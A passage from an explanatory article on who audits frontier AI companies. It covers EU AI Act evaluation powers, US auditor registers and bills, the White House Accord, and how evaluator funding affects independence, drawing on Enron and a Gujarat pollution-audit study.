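The EU has the strongest powers. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models itself, or appoint independent experts to do it, when a company's documents are not enough to show whether it is obeying the AI Act, or to investigate serious risks from the most capable models. It can demand access through an API or other technical means, including source code. If a company refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Act mainly covers models that a company has put on the EU market, while OpenAI's November agreements concentrate on training and internal use. The Commission also has no duty to evaluate models regularly, so users depend on it to choose the right cases.

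American law is moving towards private auditors. Illinois will require audits from 2028. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed two bills that Anthropic and OpenAI had both supported. One sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, and the other creates a state register of AI auditors. The policy nonprofit Fathom proposed in 2025 that governments license verification organisations to test whether companies meet safety criteria. A register helps people find an auditor and may keep out unqualified ones, but it does not by itself oblige a company to give anyone access.

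A federal bill introduced in July by Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, would use the same kind of organisation. Fathom helped draft the bill. Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators who depend on AI companies for income could start "rubber-stamping stuff" to stay in favour.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement that President Trump and technology executives presented on September 29, is for now the closest thing to a national standard in the United States. It encourages companies to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. The Accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". OpenAI says that its November agreements support its commitments under the Accord. They may well do so, since meeting those commitments takes much less access than Altman had promised 17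 days before the Accord was presented.

Courts can sometimes force a company to disclose more than it would offer an assessor. The documents showing that Anthropic had downloaded millions of pirated books came out in a lawsuit. California's case against OpenAI could also bring out internal records, though only after the events in dispute, perhaps years later.

### Who pays the assessors

Most of the evaluators are small. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, according to CNBC, though its funding is growing fast. It received $13.6 million in contributions in 2024 and announced in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. This philanthropic money lets METR work without a fee from the company it examines. By contrast, the terms OpenAI published in November 2025 said outside testers could receive money or free computing.

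Public accounts of the November agreements don't make clear who is paying for each project. Goodfire's position is the most awkward; thezvi thinks its work looks much like ordinary contract work for OpenAI, and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion. According to that report, Goodfire declined because it thought it could be more valuable on its own, so the offer doesn't show that Goodfire is under OpenAI's influence. But customers should probably treat Goodfire's findings more as help with OpenAI's research than as an independent assessment.

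Financial auditing has had this problem for much longer. In 2000, the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for consulting and other work. Andersen approved accounts that hid large debts, and Enron collapsed the following year. In 2002, Congress banned auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit and created a board to inspect their work. In its inspections for 2023, the board still found that auditors had not gathered enough evidence for their opinions in 46 percent of the audits it reviewed. The board deliberately picks many risky audits, so the share among all audits is probably lower, and a poorly supported opinion can still be right.

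AI auditing has no equivalent of these inspections, which checked the auditors and published the failures. Brundage and colleagues propose a body to do this for AI, with the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They also want auditors to disclose financial ties, wait before moving between audit work and industry, and use standard contracts so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor.

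The best evidence that payment matters comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories used to choose and pay their own auditors. Esther Duflo and colleagues found that these auditors reported 7 percent of plants as exceeding the limit for particles in the air, when about 59 percent did. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common pool and rechecked some of their readings. Auditors under the new system were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. The researchers made these changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one helped. Rechecking a chimney's emissions is also much easier than repeating an investigation of an AI training run.

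Anthropic says that funding for evaluators should eventually come from pooled or government sources. A pool like the one in Gujarat would remove evaluators' fear of losing a client's fees, but the company would still control access. METR, for example, took no fee from OpenAI in August but still needed an invitation to return after its first two days.
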